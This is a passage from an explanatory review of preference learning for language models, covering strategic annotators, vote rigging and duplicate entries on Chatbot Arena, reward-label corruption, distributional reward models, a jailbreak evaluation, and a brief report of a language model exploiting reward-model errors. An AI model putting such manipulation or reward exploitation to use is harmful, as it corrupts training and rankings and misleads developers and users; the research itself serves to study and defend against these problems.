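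They also prove that standard RLHF can itself be strategyproof if annotators always choose the option they prefer and the training comparisons match the choices that the model will face. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' result because the two papers make different assumptions about what happens after developers fit the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning steers the model towards the highest-scoring answer, whereas in the newer paper the model keeps choosing with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply.

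In the five-person example, suppose the model receives a random pair of answers and picks one with those probabilities. If everyone is honest, it picks a with probability 8/15 and b with probability 7/15. If the two annotators lie, it picks a with probability 6/15, b with probability 7/15 and c with probability 2/15. Lying therefore makes b no more likely, and it sometimes gives the liars their last choice, c, instead of their second choice, a. Lying helps them only if the model always gives the answer with the highest score, so the incentive to lie depends on how hard developers push the model towards high scores.

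### Manipulating public leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. Developers have a strong incentive to manipulate the ranking, and they can do it by adding a candidate, as in Dummett's trick, without anyone misreporting a preference.

Hays and colleagues showed that entering a second copy of a chatbot gives its developer another chance to be lucky. If ten developers have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%. Hays and colleagues also ran simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, in which some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. Such jumps are possible because the scores are close. The top model beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time.

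They propose asking developers to rank their own models. The arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it, so a copy that scores well by luck helps only if the developer picked it in advance. Developers might still misreport these rankings, for example by ranking a weaker open-weight model above a stronger closed one to protect the open-weight model's chances on an open-weight leaderboard. Applying the cap separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive.

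Dishonest votes can also distort arena rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) simulated this using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank if the voters could identify which models wrote the anonymous answers. A large dataset therefore offers little protection when the leading candidates are nearly tied.

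### How realistic is the threat to RLHF?

A reward model is harder to manipulate than a leaderboard. Arena voters can look up the models and their scores, but an annotator usually sees only two answers at a time and doesn't know how others are voting or what answers the language model will write later. In Lehtinen's model of the Borda count, voters rank their second choice last only when they expect a close race between their top two candidates and little chance for the third. Annotators will seldom know enough about particular answers to form such expectations.

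Targeting a trait would be easier. An annotator who wanted a chatbot to stop recommending a product could vote against every answer that mentioned it, even when that answer was better. The reward model might then penalize new answers that mention the product. The annotator wouldn't need to know how other people voted, only to guess that the trait was worth contesting.

One person has little influence on a large dataset as a whole. If 1,000 annotators contribute equally, each can change an answer's Borda count by at most 0.001. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal halved. But the damage barely showed up in standard accuracy tests. Someone with a narrow aim also doesn't need to halve the overall signal, because an annotator who supplies 0.1% of all comparisons could supply half of those about one obscure product.

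Annotators also have different motives. Paid raters may never use the chatbot they help to train, and they have more reason to work quickly and pass quality checks than to influence its views. Users have a stake in the result, but each usually gives little feedback. Companies and political groups could have both a strong motive and enough people to affect the result. They may not need to lie, because they can flood the system with sincere votes. Strategyproof rules do not prevent this. Under random dictatorship, for example, a small group that doubles its number of accounts nearly doubles its chance of being picked.

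These studies rely on proofs, hypothetical examples and simulations, and none reports a real case of annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a deployed model. Real cases could be hard to spot, because a strategic lie looks the same as an honest disagreement when developers pool the labels anonymously. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists protection against strategic annotators and users as an unsolved problem. Honest inconsistency of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues measured is better documented.

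## What does distributional preference learning add, and does it work?

Distributional preference learning (DPL) trains a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range should be wide when annotators disagree because of information missing from the model's input. Developers can then investigate the disagreement, or steer the language model away from answers that some people would strongly dislike. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described DPL as almost a drop-in replacement for standard training and saw its main use as detecting hidden context.

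### Two ways to represent a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the possible scores of answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). To predict a comparison, DPL treats the two answers' scores as independent random draws, and the higher score wins. The chance that a beats b is therefore

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

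where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As in standard training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. If σ were the same for every answer, this would be the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

The categorical version uses ten fixed scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and learns the probability p_i(a) that answer a has the i-th score. The chance that a beats b is the total probability of the combinations in which a scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie:

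P(a over b) = Σ_{i>j} p_i(a) p_j(b) + ½ Σ_i p_i(a) p_i(b).

The penalty takes the same form. If half of people love an answer and half hate it, this version can put half the probability at each end of the scale, whereas a normal distribution would peak in the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spreading the probability over several scores, to stabilise training.

Both versions need only a small change to the reward model, whose last layer produces two or ten numbers instead of one. The spread should remain wide for answers that people disagree about, even with unlimited comparisons, because it is not meant to reflect a shortage of data. On the synthetic problem with answers between 0 and 1, DPL's estimated variance was high above 0.8, where the hidden context matters.

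The extra numbers can also correct the ranking. In the earlier three-answer example, standard training ranks b first although a has the highest expected utility. Suppose the mean-and-variance version assigns a, b and c means of 25.3, 1.28 and 0, with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 0. It then predicts that a beats b 59.5% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. These rates are almost exactly the actual ones, and a has the highest mean. The categorical version can match all three rates exactly. DPL therefore need not follow the Borda count, but it cannot always recover expected utility, because no method that uses only pooled comparisons can (Theorem 3.4).

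### Measuring disagreement and avoiding it

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r², a standard statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The first term is the variance of the mean score across answers, and the second is the average variance within each answer's distribution. If these are 3 and 1, r² is 0.75, and under the model, hidden context accounts for the other 25% of the variation.

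Developers can also rank answers by a low quantile of their score distributions instead of the mean, which the paper calls risk-averse optimisation. It uses the 0.01 quantile, the score an answer falls below 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is about μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −1.83, while one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −1.16, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean.

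Risk-averse scoring can favor an answer that is worse on average. In the three-answer example, the worst outcomes are 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, so it picks c, even though c has the lowest expected utility and loses most of its comparisons with both a and b.

### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Jailbreaks often work by creating a conflict between the chatbot's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, into several reward models using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They ran each reward model on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often its scores matched annotators'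 judgments about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
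| Categorical DPL, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When answers were ranked by their mean scores, DPL did worse than standard training. This may be because an answer with a wide score distribution can have a high mean without reliably beating other answers, as answer *a* does in the three-answer example. With risk-averse scoring, DPL did better than standard training, though its helpfulness accuracy was about two points lower.

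Standard training chose the harmful answer in 47 pairs, mean-and-variance DPL with risk-averse scoring in 38, and the categorical version in 25. The nine-pair difference between the first two could easily come from variation between training runs, since the paper gives only one result per method. The categorical version's 22-pair improvement over standard training is more convincing.

The values of r² were also lower for the combined data, as they should be if it contains more hidden context:

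| Training data | Mean-and-variance r² | Categorical r² |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

But an r² of 0.53 is the result for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other. A single r² therefore doesn't show whether a dataset mixes criteria. Developers would have to compare it with the r² for similar unmixed data, and they may not have such data if they don't know what is hidden.

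The hidden context in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original data, most harmlessness comparisons used prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could tell from the prompt which criterion applied. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as they did. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a strong conflict between two criteria, but not how often it would find one in unaltered data. As the paper acknowledges, developers who have recorded which criterion applies to each comparison can also train a separate reward model for each criterion and combine them.

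The researchers did not train a language model against these rewards. Choosing between two existing answers is an easier test than training, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including harmful answers whose variance the reward model underestimates.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons alone do not determine the means and deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and deviation by the same positive number, changes none of the mean-and-variance model's predictions. For example, doubling every mean and deviation doubles the numerator and denominator of the fraction inside Φ.

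This doesn't affect the two uses of DPL. Multiplying everything by k multiplies both variances in r² by k², so the factor cancels. It also multiplies every quantile by k, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant shifts all the quantiles equally and doesn't change the variances.

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts. These differences don't change how risk-averse scoring ranks the answers to each prompt, but they can change r² greatly. Suppose two prompts each have two answers, with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1. Then r² is 0.5. Adding 10 to the first prompt's means and subtracting 10 from the second's raises r² to 0.99 without changing any prediction about a comparison that annotators would make. In practice, the neural network and how it is trained lead to particular values, so r² may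 still be informative, but the data don't guarantee that it is.

The categorical version uses a fixed range of scores but has a similar problem, because its predictions depend only on the order of the ten scores. Suppose the only scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and one answer always scores 0.5 while another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0.5. Changing the middle score to 0.3 would give the second answer the higher mean without changing any prediction. A ranking by quantile would also stay the same, which is a point in favour of risk-averse scoring.

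DPL also assumes that the two answers' utilities are drawn independently, which causes a more serious problem. In the theory of hidden context, one person judges both answers, so the same z affects both utilities. Suppose half of all annotators are generous and half are strict. Generous annotators value answer a at 1.1 and b at 1, while strict ones value a at −0.9 and b at −1. Everyone prefers a. But if a's score came from one randomly chosen annotator and b's from another, a would win only 75% of the time. To fit the comparisons, DPL must therefore learn something other than the true distributions.

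This matters for risk-averse scoring. In the Pell Grant example, including the grant information was worth 10 to low-income users and −1 to the rest, and leaving it out was worth 0 to everyone. The 0.01 quantile is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so risk-averse scoring leaves it out, as standard training does. If including the information were instead worth 0 to everyone, and leaving it out were worth −10 to low-income users and 1 to the rest, each person's preference would be as strong as before and every comparison would come out the same. But the 0.01 quantile would then be 0 with the information and −10 without it, so risk-averse scoring would include it.

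Comparisons can't distinguish these cases. Adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities never changes that person's choices, but it can change which answer's utility varies most across people. Whether risk-averse scoring protects the poorer students therefore depends on how utility levels compare between people, which the data don't contain.

### Tests on real disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the mean-and-variance version on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreements the researchers sampled involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request rather than plain mistakes.

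They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They measured how often each model agreed with individual annotators and how well it identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. The second measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
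|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

DPL detected disagreement slightly better than chance but was more than ten points less accurate than standard training. Zhang and colleagues modified DPL by allowing the two scores to be correlated, which accounts for the generous and strict annotators, and by using labels that distinguish slight from strong preferences. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These cut-offs fix the scale of the scores, since doubling them all would now reduce the number of predicted ties.

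The drop in accuracy may not be inherent to DPL. Fang and colleagues trained a similar model on the proportion of annotators who preferred each answer, using the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. When trained on MultiPref, it scored 73.2% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. When trained on HelpSteer3, it scored 78.7% against 79.4%. Modelling the variance therefore made little difference to accuracy, and the variance estimates added little information because they closely tracked the mean.

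To fix this, Fang and colleagues collect two extra labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its quality must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeded the low one only 69% of the time, the standard deviation would be 2. Because the anchors apply to each answer separately, they also remove the problem of different scales for different prompts.

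With anchors from a DeepSeek language model, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4% for MultiPref and 83.8% for HelpSteer3. The anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2% on a second benchmark, PPE-P, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The competing methods did not receive the anchor labels, so some of the improvement may come from DeepSeek's extra judgements rather than from a better estimate of the variance. The labels came from a single AI judge or, in another version, an existing reward model, so the variance estimated with them may not be disagreement among people.

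Fang and colleagues did train a language model, the step missing from the jailbreak experiment. They judged its answers with a larger reward model not used in training. When the plain mean-and-variance model supplied the rewards, answer quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit errors in them. With the anchored model, quality remained stable. Using lower quantiles also helped the anchored model pick the best of several answers. These results support risk-averse scoring, but only once the extra labels have established what the variance means.

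### Recovering separate groups

Even a perfect distribution for each answer wouldn't show which people like which answers. Suppose half of all users want detailed answers and half want short ones. DPL can give both kinds of answer a wide distribution, but it can't show that the people who like one kind dislike the other, and it can't give each group the kind it prefers.

Variational preference learning, a method that followed DPL, tries to tailor the reward model to each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder network to turn a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers describing that user's tastes. The reward model receives this list along with each answer. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's other choices and penalises descriptions that stray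 far from a standard normal distribution. Unlike DPL, the method requires developers to know which comparisons came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues tested this with two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest. They kept only the pairs on which the users disagreed, so any method that ranks answers the same way for everyone was bound to score about 50%. With reward models based on GPT-2, their method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.6% for DPL and 49.8% for Bradley-Terry. The result shows that it helps to know which user is choosing, but not that DPL fails to detect disagreement. With four simulated users the gap was smaller, with their method scoring 61.5% and DPL 52.9%.

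The problem of scale appears here too, since the learned scores were far larger for some users than for others. To correct this, Poddar and colleagues replaced each score with the answer's average chance of beating other answers for that user. This amounts to a Borda count within one person's preferences, so it doesn't mix different people's preferences.

The encoder can also stop distinguishing between users. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that its descriptions could drift towards the same standard normal distribution for everyone, which reduces the penalty to zero. Replacing a description with random noise then made almost no difference to the reward model's predictions, so they were no longer personalized. Kim and Kim's modified training method avoided this.

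### Distributions with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation, that a normal distribution has only one peak. Its model uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators, to refine a random number into a plausible score for the answer in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can form any number of clusters.

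Several people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. When their ratings differed by at most one point, the model's scores formed separate clusters in 37.6% of cases. This rose to 63.2% when some ratings were high and others low. The model therefore responds to disagreement, but it also often predicts separate camps where people nearly agree. These results come from a version trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on comparisons. Comparisons alone did not supply the distances between clusters, so the team had to invent target scores, always placing the preferred answer one point above the other.

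Penalising wide distributions helped only slightly. When the model chose the best of several answers, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The penalty was much milder than the 2.33 standard deviations used in the jailbreak experiment, and most of the answers did not involve a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Setting aside uncertain cases helped more. On pairs of answers judged for helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers left out the 30% the model was least certain about. An ordinary reward model can also set aside pairs with close scores, so the improvement may not require a full distribution. The result still fits Hadfield-Menell's view that the method is most useful for finding cases people should examine.

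Wang and colleagues also used their diffusion model to train a chatbot, which scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. A chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 73.6. The diffusion model's default score is the average of its samples, so this small gain is not evidence that penalising disagreement makes a better chatbot.
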